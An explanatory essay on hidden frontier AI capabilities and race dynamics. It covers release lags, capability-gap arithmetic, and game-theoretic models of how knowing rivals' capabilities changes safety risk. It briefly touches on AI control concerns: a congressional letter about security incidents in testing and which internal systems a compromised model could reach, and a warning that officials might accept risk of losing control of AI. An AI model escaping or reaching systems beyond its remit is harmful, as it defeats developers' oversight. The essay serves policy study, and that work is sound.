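# Unreleased frontier AI capabilities and uncertainty in AI races

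## What developers hold back and what rivals can see

In a risk report covering events up to 15 July 2026, Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, described an internal model, Model 2, that was stronger than any it then sold. Its staff used Model 2 heavily for coding and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

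A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached. Every such model exists for a while before anyone outside the company can use it, and some are never released. Unreleased capability is what a developer's or a state's best model can do that no publicly available model can. Rivals have to guess at this capability because they cannot test it.

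Rivals were already guessing at each other's unreleased capabilities in 2025. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 that August, it held back for months another model that had reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Acharya and Delaney, in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, considered that model typical of a growing class of systems well ahead of what the public could use. By November 2026, more than two dozen people close to Anthropic and OpenAI had told Mills that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026). A rival who reads this learns that the internal models are ahead, but little about how far.

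### From training to release

A frontier model starts with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across a large body of data. Developers track progress with log-perplexity, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. Lower is better. Developers usually keep this figure a trade secret, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. In November 2026, however, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), disclosed the company's trend and acknowledged that competitors would now see more clearly where it stood. The figures fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and then to about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began to solve long-open mathematical problems consistently. A rival would still struggle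 to place itself on that curve. OpenAI measured its models on a held-out snapshot of its own code, which competitors presumably do not have, and the figures do not include improvements from later training.

Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers fine-tune the model and apply reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and earns rewards for passing tests. This produces several versions of the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the models and their test results, mentions snapshots from various points in training and a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. Employees see all of these versions. Anthropic also engages crowd workers through outside platforms to compare answers and attack its models, so a few non-employees see some outputs, though probably not enough to judge how strong the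 finished model will be.

Internal deployment begins when the developer's own staff start using the model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how the model may then read private code, change experimental code and launch training runs, often with fewer safeguards than a customer would meet. Staff learn a great deal from daily use, but outsiders learn almost nothing, because user reports, academic probing and competitors' tests all require outside access. Governments learn a little more. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI signed in September 2025, requires the developers it covers to give the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. Kwon and Casper point out that the company keeps the underlying test data and that the law provides no independent check.

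Safety testing overlaps with internal deployment. Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5.1 extensively for their own research and engineering before its release, while evaluations were under way. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* recommends that developers test for dangerous abilities before staff use a model widely, since theft and internal misuse can happen before a launch. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, is one of the few outsiders with early access to developers' internal information, and rival developers have no such arrangement. For Mythos 5.1, it received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic also gave METR an unpublished supplementary document for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers an earlier Anthropic report.

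In a restricted release, selected outside organisations get access to a model and the public does not, so most people may read about its capabilities without being able to test them. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its *System Card* (2026) for the model publicly reported a striking leap on many benchmarks, but only a handpicked group of technology and cybersecurity companies could run the model. Nine days later, Anthropic put a weaker model on general sale and openly said it was weaker, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported.

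Once a model is public, anyone can use it, including rival developers with their own private tests, but those tests may not reveal everything the model can do. Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released to the public on 1 September 2026, has exactly the same weights (the numbers that are set in training and make up the model) as Mythos 5.1, which only vetted customers can use directly. Fable 5.1 has additional safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, so a rival's test results in those fields reflect the safeguards as well as the model's abilities.

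### Existence, capability and method

A developer can hide that a project exists, how capable the resulting model is, or how the model works. It can also reveal one of these and keep the others secret.

A developer can reveal a model's existence by accident. On 26 March 2026, after a data leak, Anthropic confirmed that early-access customers were testing a model more capable than any it had released (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*). Before the leak, rivals would not have known to ask about it. METR has criticised companies for developing models in secret and announcing them only on release, because this practice exposes the public to risks it knows nothing about. METR concedes that the secrecy gives some protection, since thieves are less likely to go after a model they have never heard of.

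Rivals can learn part of what an unreleased model can do. OpenAI's competition result showed them that its hidden model could do at least that much mathematics, but not how much more it could do or how good it was at other tasks, such as hacking. A fuller disclosure, such as Anthropic's risk report, leaves less uncertainty, but readers have to take it on trust, and it goes out of date. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Mowshowitz welcomed the document on the presumption that the company was not leaving out the worst, and remarked that its cut-off date, a month before publication, now seemed a long time ago. Anthropic had also redacted many of its indicators of how far AI was speeding up its own research.

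A developer may not know exactly how capable its own models are, so even a rival who read all its internal documents might be left with a range of estimates. Anthropic said that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. METR found that the February 2026 report's judgement on whether the company's models could automate research rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

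A developer can keep its method (the data, the algorithms and the training recipe) secret long after it releases the model to the public. Anthropic, for example, describes the training data for Fable 5.1 only as a proprietary mix of public, private and synthetic material. A rival that learns how capable the model is can judge its own position, but that knowledge doesn't close the gap. Obtaining the method would let the rival start to catch up, even if it didn't know how far behind it was.

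### How a lag becomes a gap

Release lag is the time between a model's first internal use (or the end of its training, if the developer gives that date) and its public release. The capability gap is the difference in measured ability between the best internal model and the best public one. These are separate measures, though people tend to confuse them. A model that its developer never releases has no release lag to measure, but it may create a large or small capability gap.

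Converting months into capability requires a scale, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research organisation Epoch AI. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* explains that the ECI combines many benchmarks into a single score for comparing models. As in exam scoring, the method uses the pattern of results to estimate how hard each test is and how able each model is, so two models can be compared without having taken all the same tests. Anthropic computes its own version with internal test results, and its scores do not match Epoch's public ones.

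The other common scale is the task time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model completes at a given success rate, often 50% or 80%. Task length here means the time a skilled person would need to do the task.

If the best internal model and the best public model lie on the same trend, L months apart, and capability rises by r ECI points a year, the gap between them is r × L/12 points. Anthropic estimates in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* that capability on its version of the index rose about 15.5 points a year before the release of Claude Opus 4.5. At roughly 15 points a year, a three-month lag means a gap of about 4 points, and a nine-month lag about 11. If time horizons double every T months, the internal model's horizon is 2^(L/T) times the public model's. With a doubling every four months, it is about 1.7 times as long for a three-month lag and 4.8 times as long for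 a nine-month lag. If the public model can manage a ten-hour task, the internal model can manage a task of roughly 17 hours in the first case and 48 in the second.

A rival who knows only that the lag is between three and nine months faces an uncertainty 7.5 ECI points wide. That is roughly the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's chart that they score about 153 and 161.

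If progress speeds up while the release lag stays the same, the gap between the developer's unreleased and public capabilities widens, because each month of lag contains more improvement. The rival's uncertainty grows too. In the table below, the faster ECI rate of 28.8 points a year is Anthropic's estimate of growth from Opus 4.5 onward, and the three-month doubling is hypothetical.

| Release lag | ECI gap at 15 points a year | ECI gap at 28.8 points a year | Horizon factor, doubling every 4 months | Horizon factor, doubling every 3 months |
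|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.75 | 7.2 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 6 months | 7.5 | 14.4 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 9 months | 11.25 | 21.6 | 4.8 | 8 |

Progress has probably not sped up permanently. By September 2026, Anthropic had concluded that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump that raised the whole trend line but left its slope about the same. Such a jump opens a large gap between the developer's internal model and the public one, which closes when the new model is released. A rival who relies on the average rate of progress will therefore be badly wrong when the hidden model matters most.

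The figures are also less exact than they look. Anthropic scored Mythos 5.1 at 161.98, with a 95% interval from 158.2 to 169.0. The company could test the model as much as it liked, yet that interval is about as wide as the gap from a nine-month lag, though some of the error would presumably cancel when comparing two models on the same tests. Time horizons depend increasingly on which tasks the testers choose, as *My picture of the present in AI* notes. A general score can also fail to reflect a model's ability in the field a rival cares about. When Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* applied a version of the ECI method to about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, Mythos Preview came out around seven months ahead of the trend in that field.

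### Who wants to know, and why

Rival developers want to know how far ahead or behind they are, because that affects when to launch and how long they can test. They also want any clues to each other's methods.

A rival state has other worries. It would want to know what a developer's internal models could do to it, whether the developer's government can use them, and how well the company protects the weights. Acharya and Delaney argue that internal models are the first to acquire abilities useful for cyberattacks or for designing biological weapons, and that adversaries badly want to steal them.

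The home government wants to know what capabilities its own companies have and whether they have them under control. Unlike a rival, it can ask the companies, but they may not answer fully. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic about security incidents during model testing, the office of US Representative Casar listed questions that it said the company had not fully answered, including which models and time period a review of 141,006 test runs had covered and which internal systems a compromised model could reach. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where federal inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time.

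Knowing what AI models can do is useful to the public mostly as a warning. METR gives the example of image generators. People may be fooled by fake pictures if they do not know that a model can produce a photorealistic picture of anything, and knowing this lets them be suitably skeptical.

Competing developers and states might speed up because of what they cannot see. If the rival that puts the lag between three and nine months thinks every value in that range is equally likely, it should expect a gap of 7.5 points at the 15-point annual rate. If it plans for about 11 points instead, it is assuming the worst case, in which the hidden capability is at the top of the plausible range. It might then cut its own safety testing to make up almost 4 points that, on its own estimate, are probably not there. Or it might plan for the average, or ignore hidden models and watch only what competitors sell.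 It is therefore unclear whether, and when, uncertainty makes competitors race harder.

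## Formal models: does knowing a rival's capability make a race safer?

Game theorists have studied this question with small mathematical models of a race in which competitors trade safety for speed. A developer can't use these models to find out what its rivals are holding back, but a modeller can vary how much competitors know about each other, keep everything else the same, and calculate how the danger changes. In the best-known model, knowing a rival's capability sometimes makes a disaster more likely.

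### One prize, and a price for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, x, between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its performance in the race is x − s. The team with the highest performance wins and builds the AI. The AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

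A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − η, where η (eta) measures enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins when η = 0, and considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster when η = 1. Most of the figures below use η = 0.9, which describes bitter rivals who value the other's safe victory at only a tenth of their own success.

The higher the maximum capability μ, the more talent and resources matter relative to recklessness. A team that drops every precaution gains one unit of performance. If μ is 1, the weakest possible team can just match the strongest by dropping all its precautions while the strongest keeps all of its own. If μ is 2, the gap in capability is often too wide to close this way.

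Each team picks the safety level that is best for it given what the others do. These choices form a Nash equilibrium if no team can gain by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

### What each side knows

Suppose first that two developers know neither their own capability nor each other's. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the AI research of the time, when people knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. If one developer reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth sη, the difference between winning and letting an equally careful rival win. The developer also loses ε/2 in expected payoff, because it wins half the time and is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster when it does. The gain and loss are equal at s = μ/(2η).

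In the private-information case, each developer knows its own capability but only the probabilities for its rival's. This case most resembles frontier AI, where developers test their own internal models and guess at everyone else's. A developer's safety in equilibrium is x/(1 + η). Weak developers cut safety deeply because they would probably lose anyway and so have little to risk, while strong developers can take more care.

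In the public-information case, both developers know both capabilities, and only the gap between them matters. The leader always wins, but it must set its safety low enough that the laggard doesn't gain by overtaking. If the leader's safety is s, the laggard can overtake by dropping its own safety to just under s minus the gap, and winning is then worth that same amount to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − η)s. The two options are equal when s is the gap divided by η, so the leader picks that level. Once the gap reaches η, the leader can take every precaution.

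The table gives the risk of disaster for two developers with η = 0.9, averaged over all the capabilities they might have. Safety cannot exceed 1, so 1 replaces any higher value a formula gives.

| What the developers know | Winner's safety | Risk at μ = 1 | Risk at μ = 1.44 | Risk at μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | μ/(2η) | 44% | 20% | 0% |
| Only their own | x/(1 + η) | 65% | 49% | 30% |
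| Both | gap/η | 63% | 49% | 38% |

The risk is lowest in every case when developers know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. But frontier developers know something about their own capabilities, even if their tests give only a range of estimates, so the relevant comparison for hidden models is between the lower two rows. Making capabilities public reduces the risk by about two percentage points when μ is 1 and raises it by about eight when μ is 2.

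These are modest differences beside what other parts of the model do. If enmity falls from 0.9 to 0.5 while μ stays at 2, the risk drops from 30% to 19% with private information and from 38% to 23% with public information. More competitors make things much worse. With five developers, μ = 2 and enmity back at 0.9, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 56% when nobody knows anything and about 64% in each of the other two cases, so it hardly matters any more whether rivals can see each other. (When μ is very high, adding developers can lower the risk under private information, because the winner of a large field is then unlikely to be weak.)

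Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, used the same model to study a way of lowering enmity. Developers would pledge a share of any enormous profits from AI to good causes, so that losing the race would be less bad for them. If they pledge half, and regard a rival's donations as 40% as bad as a disaster, enmity falls from 0.9 to about 0.56. With public information and μ = 1, this lowers the risk from 63% to 46%. Developers in the model rarely want to back out of the pledge once they learn each other's capabilities.

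### Near ties and wide leads

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, generalised the model and explained why knowing a rival's capability can make a race safer or more dangerous. Competitors compete less when they learn that one is far ahead, but take more safety risks to get ahead when they learn that they are close.

In a race where μ = 2 and η = 0.9, a leader with a capability of 1.5 that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of 1.5/1.9, or about 0.79, regardless of its rival's capability. This leaves a 21% risk. If both sides know each other's capabilities, the leader's choice depends on the gap between them. Against a rival with a capability of 0.5, the gap is 1, so the leader takes full precautions and the risk falls to zero. Against a rival with a capability of 1.3, the gap is only 0.2, so the leader's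 safety level drops to 0.22 and the risk rises to 78%.

The average over all possible pairs depends on how common near ties are. With μ = 2, about 30% of pairs are far enough apart for the leader to be completely safe. With μ = 1 hardly any are, yet public information is still slightly safer on average, because private information is so dangerous when both competitors are weak. Private information is dangerous only if the winner is weak, which at perfect decisiveness requires both competitors to be weak. As μ grows, the chance of this falls as 1/μ², while the chance that the two are close together falls only as 1/μ. Public information is therefore more dangerous when capability matters a great deal.

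Emery-Xu and colleagues state in their published article that, in a race where the better performer always wins, public information is riskier than private information if μ > ((η + 1)³ + η²)/(3η). At η = 0.9, that means a μ above 2.84. But the table shows that public information is already riskier at μ = 2, so the condition cannot be exact. The article's own equilibrium strategies lead to an exponent of 2 instead of 3, provided that μ is at least 1 + η. At η = 0.5, this lowers the threshold from 2.42 to 1.67. At η = 0.9, the switch comes at a still lower μ of about 1.44, where the private formula still applies to every developer without reaching its cap. The printed condition is therefore sufficient but too strict, and relying on it would make openness seem safer than secrecy in some races where the model implies the opposite.

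More generally, private information is always at least as risky as no information. A developer with no information chooses a safety level of μ/(2η), while the strongest possible developer chooses μ/(1 + η) when it knows its own strength. Since η is at most 1, the first level is at least as high as the second, so even the strongest developer is no more careful than one that knows nothing. Part of the reason is that developers who know they are strong give up some of their advantage for safety, which narrows the range of everyone's performance. At η = 0.9, the range shrinks to a little under half its width. A small cut in safety then overtakes about twice as many possible rivals, which makes cutting more tempting for every developer. Developers who know they are weak, at the bottom of the range, also have almost nothing to lose.

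A developer that doesn't know its own model's capability may also not know how dangerous the model is. These equations leave out that risk, so they aren't a reason to test models less.

### When luck also decides

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a developer that is ahead by any amount at all is certain to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues thought this unrealistic. In their version, the chance that developer i beats developer j follows a logistic contest function:

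P(i wins) = e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ))

Here k is performance (x − s), e is the base of natural logarithms, and m is decisiveness, which measures how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. When m is 0, the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning when m is 6 and an 88% chance when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the leader becomes certain to win and the model reduces to the older one.

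The formulas for safety then become more complicated because they have to include luck. Let F be the cumulative distribution of a competitor's capability after adding the luck of the race. With no information, safety is μ/(2η[F(μ) − F(0)]). With private information, it is the integral of F^η up to x, divided by F(x)^η. At perfect decisiveness, F(x) is x/μ, and both formulas reduce to the expressions in the table. The public case has no simple formula except in that limit, and Emery-Xu and colleagues solved it by computer.

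Risk generally rises with decisiveness, because few will cut corners if doing so barely improves their odds. In a simulation with μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, private information is riskier than public information when m is below about 6, and public information is riskier above that.

Near ties explain most of this reversal. When two rivals are equally capable and both know it, the equilibrium safety level is 2/(ηm). With η = 0.9, that is 0.11 when m is 20, 0.37 when m is 6, and 0.74 when m is 3. When m is below about 2.2, both rivals take every precaution, because taking fewer would not improve their odds enough to be worthwhile. The great danger of public information therefore disappears quickly as m falls and luck matters more.

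When each developer's capability is private information, the danger declines more slowly. A weak developer can't tell when its rival is too far ahead to catch, so it still has some reason to take risks even when the returns are poor. Luck also lets weak developers win more often, and they take the fewest precautions.

With μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, the public and private cases are almost exactly equally risky at perfect decisiveness, at 49.5% each. So the extra danger of public information, which appears above m = 6 in the simulation, disappears again as m goes to infinity. With a larger μ the extra danger would remain, and with a smaller μ the private case would be riskier in the limit. The crossover at m = 6 is therefore specific to this pair of parameter values.

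It is hard to say whether frontier AI is a decisive race. Emery-Xu and colleagues associate high decisiveness with improving an existing technology, where people know how effort turns into success, and low decisiveness with early research. Their example of a shift from low to high is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much an extra year of work would achieve. By 1942, the United States knew enough to forecast accurately how long the remaining work would take. The steady trend in OpenAI's pretraining figures suggests that AI developers also know much about how effort turns into success, but Anthropic's one-time jump with Mythos Preview suggests that luck or insight still matters. The market also has no obvious end point, and a developer that is second this month may lead next month. If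 that continues, a small lead is worth less than in a race for a single prize, and openness looks better.

### What the models leave out

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a losing developer causes no harm because only the winner switches its AI on. This assumption fits poorly with internal deployment, where a company can have an accident with a model it never releases. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore treat overall safety as a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's safety. If both count equally, η = 0.9 and the race is perfectly decisive, the risk with no information rises from 44% to 69% at μ = 1, and from zero to 39% at μ = 2. The risk rises because each side gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer. In their simulations, the risk also rises under private and public information.

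Both models also assume that competitors share correct beliefs about the range of possible capabilities and how likely each value is, though a developer may be unsure where its rival lies in that range. As a result, the article's model cannot quite reproduce one of its examples, the missile gap of the 1950s, when the United States badly misjudged Soviet strength.

At perfect decisiveness, a developer with private information chooses x/(1 + η), which does not depend on μ. Widening the range of capabilities a rival might have therefore leaves the developer's choice unchanged. The developer is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by cutting safety, but the cut also puts it ahead of fewer possible rivals, and these effects cancel out. The exact cancellation depends on every capability being equally likely. Still, greater uncertainty alone is not enough to make anyone in this model race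 harder. A theory of worst-case racing needs a further assumption, such as a belief that the rival's capability is more likely to be at the high end of the range, or a particular fear of being far behind.

The race in these models also lasts only one round. Each developer chooses its level of safety once, before seeing its rival launch anything, and cannot revise the choice. Its capability is fixed, so it can't respond to a suspected rival by buying more chips or hiring more researchers. It can't drop out either, and the only way it can race harder is to cut safety. Developers that feel threatened might instead spend more or release sooner, but the models don't include either response.

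The players also don't choose what to reveal, because the modeller decides whether the race is private or public. This leaves out much of what makes hidden AI models interesting. The leader with a capability of 1.5, for example, has a safety of 0.79 under private information. If it knew the rival's capability, it would gain from making everything public when the gap was greater than about 0.71, because it could then be more careful and still win. It would prefer secrecy when the gap was smaller. A rival who understood this might take silence as evidence of a close race, so staying silent would reveal some information about the gap. Emery-Xu and colleagues name voluntary disclosure and spying as subjects for further work.

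In practice, developers also have only partial information about their rivals. A developer that can test a rival's public model learns the minimum that the rival can do, and perhaps has some idea of the lag before release. Its knowledge therefore falls between the private-information and public-information cases. As it learns more, the risk will not always change smoothly from the level in one case to the level in the other. For example, a launch that reveals a rival close behind may create the danger of a near tie before anyone knows the exact gap.

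The model also assumes that each unit of safety reduces performance by one unit and that everyone knows how well precautions work. In an August 2023 draft, Emery-Xu and colleagues called these assumptions restrictive and suggested that competitors who dislike risk would invest less in safety if they doubted that it worked. In a plain-language summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, they also warned readers against updating too strongly on any one model, including their own. That warning seems right, given how easily the ranking of secrecy and openness changes.

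### Races that unfold over time

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe built a dynamic model in which the race takes time and every competitor's capability is common knowledge. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that, in this model, a larger capability gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. The one-round model is more reassuring, because a wide and visible lead always allows the leader to be careful. Even there, a laggard far behind chooses a safety level of only 1 − η, or 0.1 among bitter rivals. This does no harm as long as the laggard is certain to lose, but it could do considerable harm if the laggard had time to catch up or if its own accidents counted.

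In the one-round models, disclosure is always truthful and everyone believes it. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* drops that assumption. In this model, two AI labs each have a private system that warns of danger. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A lab may suspect that its rival is exaggerating a risk to slow it down. If a lab discloses selectively to make a warning look more severe, it can destroy trust in shared evidence. A warning is most credible when the lab receiving it is close to being able to verify the evidence itself.

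Rivals have the most to learn about hidden models from a developer that is far ahead, but they are also least able to check what it tells them. In the formal model, both labs can also require too high a level of risk before they act, because they fear losing their place in the race. Even compelling evidence then fails to produce joint action. Better information about a hidden model might therefore change rivals' beliefs but not their actions.

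Openness does much better in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models labs choosing how fast to go. Each lab gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the catastrophic risk that its speed adds. In an illustrative calibration, three racing labs get through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, while a common rule on how much of their effort goes into research would stretch it to 69 months. If every lab published its capability findings at once, they would all slow to the coordinated pace without such a rule, because none could get ahead.

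Gan's result differs from the 38% and 30% in the table because the labs share different things. In the public-information case, competitors learn how capable the others are, but the laggard stays behind. In Gan's case, they share the findings themselves, which removes the lead. A rival that saw a benchmark score for an unreleased model would learn how far behind it was but get no help in catching up, so Gan's result lends little support to disclosures of that kind. The result also assumes an ideal form of open source that no leading developer practises.

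*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) addresses unreleased AI capabilities most directly, by separating what firms have internally from what they have deployed. In its model, a firm's internal capability becomes visible to its rival, and starts to produce profits and risk, only after a deployment lag. Both firms may keep to a slower pace because a disaster would hurt them both. But a longer lag makes speeding up more attractive, because a firm that does so can build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

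Suppose two firms agree to advance by 5 ECI points a year, and one secretly continues at 15. It gains a lead of 2.5 points if the rival sees nothing for three months, and 7.5 points if the lag is nine months. The rates are invented, but the lead grows in proportion to the lag at any pair of rates.

One part of the set-up is doubtful, because internal models are useful and risky before any launch. If the hidden model speeds up the firm's research, the secret lead will grow faster than in the example, and the temptation to cheat will be stronger. The possibility of accidents during internal use would weaken that temptation, since the cheating firm would bear some of the extra risk before it earned anything.

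This result is more relevant to unreleased models than the comparison of private and public information, because it concerns the delay between having a capability and showing it. It also shows how hidden capability can cause racing without exaggerated fears. A firm can estimate its rival's delay correctly and still be unable to tell, until the delay ends, whether the rival is keeping to the agreed pace. If the firm thinks cheating is likely enough, it may speed up first, even if the rival has kept its word.

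## Why hidden capabilities may lead to worst-case racing

Since greater uncertainty about a rival doesn't by itself make a developer in the standard race model take more risks, anyone who thinks that hidden models make competitors race harder needs a further reason. One candidate is that some mistakes cost more than others. The argument then goes like this:

1. A competitor cannot observe its rival's best model.
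2. Underestimating the rival would cost the competitor more than overestimating it.
3. The competitor therefore plans as if the rival's hidden capability were at the top of the plausible range.
4. To keep up with this imagined rival, it moves faster and reveals less, and the real rival takes this as confirmation of its own fears.

Two developers could then race hard against each other even if neither was hiding much and both would rather have slowed down.

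Rivals almost certainly can't see each other's best models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two states could therefore disagree about which was ahead, and both could enter a confrontation expecting to win.

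The claim about costs is more doubtful, and most of the argument depends on it. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the classic reasons for believing it, though the paper is about armies and navies. It treats relations between states as a game in which each side either cooperates, for example by not arming, or defects. The strongest driver of competition is the fear of cooperating while the other side defects. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what the other side does, but the easier a state is to destroy, the riskier it is to wait for clear evidence. For example, American supporters of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviet Union got it first, while opponents thought the United States would be safe enough even if it fell behind.

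By this reasoning, hidden models should worry states more than companies. A company that underestimates its rival may lose customers, but it usually gets another chance with its next model. It has more to fear if it expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI research so quickly that a lead of a few months becomes decisive. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, warn that government officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

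Overestimating a rival also does harm. Jervis argues that when a state reacts quickly to another's arms, the money it spends on its own matters less than the lost gains from cooperation and the greater danger of needless arms races and wars. An AI developer that reacted this way would also risk accidents with models it had tested too little. Jervis thinks that statesmen who overlook the harms of arming will believe they can "play it safe" by arming whenever they are in doubt. He quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 that compared what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum favoured building, but left out the case in which neither country built.

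### How fears confirm each other

The argument's last step is an old idea in international relations called the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Jervis wrote in a 1976 book, quoted in the NonZero Newsletter, that states seeking to defend themselves get "too much and too little", because they gain the ability to attack and other states arm in response. A strong internal model can likewise be used for both defense and attack. If it can find the flaws in its developer's software, it can probably find them in a rival's.

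The spiral model describes how such reactions reinforce each other. Scholars disagree about whether a spiral requires misperception. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare use "spiral model" only for conflicts fuelled by misperception and call those that arise without it "security dilemma" conflicts. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, an article on Jervis's work, presents the security dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model.

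If two developers race because each overestimates the other's hidden models, showing them the models' true capabilities should help. It will help much less if each fears what the other might do later. A developer that sees a rival's test scores today still can't know what the rival will train next, just as a state that correctly believes its neighbour is peaceful can't know who will govern there in ten years.

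Jervis also describes a misunderstanding that could easily arise between AI developers. A state may assume that everyone knows its arms are defensive. It then takes any objection as proof that the objector is aggressive, and doesn't see that its own arms caused the alarm. Similarly, a developer that holds back a model on safety grounds may think its reasons are obvious. When a rival speeds up in response, the developer concludes that the rival is reckless, but the rival may have thought the developer was quietly building a lead.

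Secrecy is not a reliable sign of strength. Emery-Xu and colleagues report the political scientist Kydd's finding that states with a reputation for weakness tend to arm in private, because this gets them better terms in later bargaining. A rival that always takes secrecy as a sign of strength will sometimes fear a competitor that is behind.

These reactions don't have to grow without limit. How far they go depends on how strongly competitors react to each other, not just on whether they react. Suppose one developer overestimates its rival and raises its pace by 4 ECI points a year, and each side then answers every increase by the other with one half as large. The increases soon die away, and the first developer ends up about 5.3 points a year faster than before. If each response is 90% as large as the increase before it, the first developer ends up about 21 points a year faster. If each side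 matches the other in full, the increases continue at least until someone runs out of chips or money.

### Assuming the worst and weighing the odds

If underestimating a rival does more harm than overestimating it, a planner who minimizes expected losses will prepare for capabilities above the middle of the estimated range. A planner who prepares for capabilities near the top of that range is therefore not necessarily assuming the worst.

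Consider again the rival whose lag is equally likely to be anywhere from three to nine months. At 15 ECI points a year, its hidden gap is between 3.75 and 11.25 points. Suppose underestimating the gap by a point is k times as bad as overestimating it by a point. Planning for a slightly larger gap then reduces the loss by k per point if the true gap is above the plan, and increases it by 1 per point if the true gap is below. The planner should keep raising the plan until the chance that the true gap is below it reaches k/(k + 1).

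If k is 1, the planner prepares for 7.5 points, the middle of the range. If k is 3, the planner prepares for about 9.4 points, and if k is 9, for 10.5. A planner who follows a worst-case rule prepares for 11.25 points regardless of k.

In practice, 10.5 and 11.25 would be hard to tell apart, but the two planners respond differently to new information. Suppose a leak makes the lag 90% likely to be between three and five months and 10% likely to be between five and nine. The planner with a k of 3 then prepares for about 5.8 points, while the worst-case planner stays at 11.25 because nine months is still possible.

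In this calculation, unlike in the standard race model, uncertainty alone can change a competitor's plans. If the lag could be anywhere from one to eleven months, the average is still six, but the planner with a k of 3 prepares for 10.6 points instead of 9.4. The effect reverses when overestimating is the worse mistake, so a planner with a k of one third prepares for 4.4 points instead of 5.6. Hidden models might therefore lead competitors to plan for a stronger or a weaker rival, depending on which mistake they fear more.

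### A leader that doesn't know it is ahead

Even a competitor that plans for a stronger rival may not race harder. Its response depends on whether it then thinks it is slightly ahead, level or far behind.

Emery-Xu and colleagues' public-information strategies for a perfectly decisive race can illustrate this, though they did not work out this case. The leader's safety is again the gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, and the laggard's is (1 − η) times the leader's. Suppose a developer is ahead by 0.5 but wrongly credits its rival with some hidden capability, while the rival knows the true gap. The table shows the risk of disaster.

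| What the leader believes | Risk at enmity 0.9 | Risk at enmity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| It is ahead by 0.5 (true) | 44% | 0% |
| It is ahead by 0.1 | 89% | 50% |
| It is behind by 0.4 | 96% | 20% |

The leader wins in every case, so the risk depends only on its own safety level. When η is 0.9 and the leader thinks it is ahead by 0.1, it chooses a safety level of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. When it thinks it is behind by 0.4, it uses the laggard's formula and chooses 0.1 × 0.4/0.9, or about 0.04. The rival could not gain by overtaking in any of these cases, so the figures would be the same even if the rival foresaw the leader's mistake.

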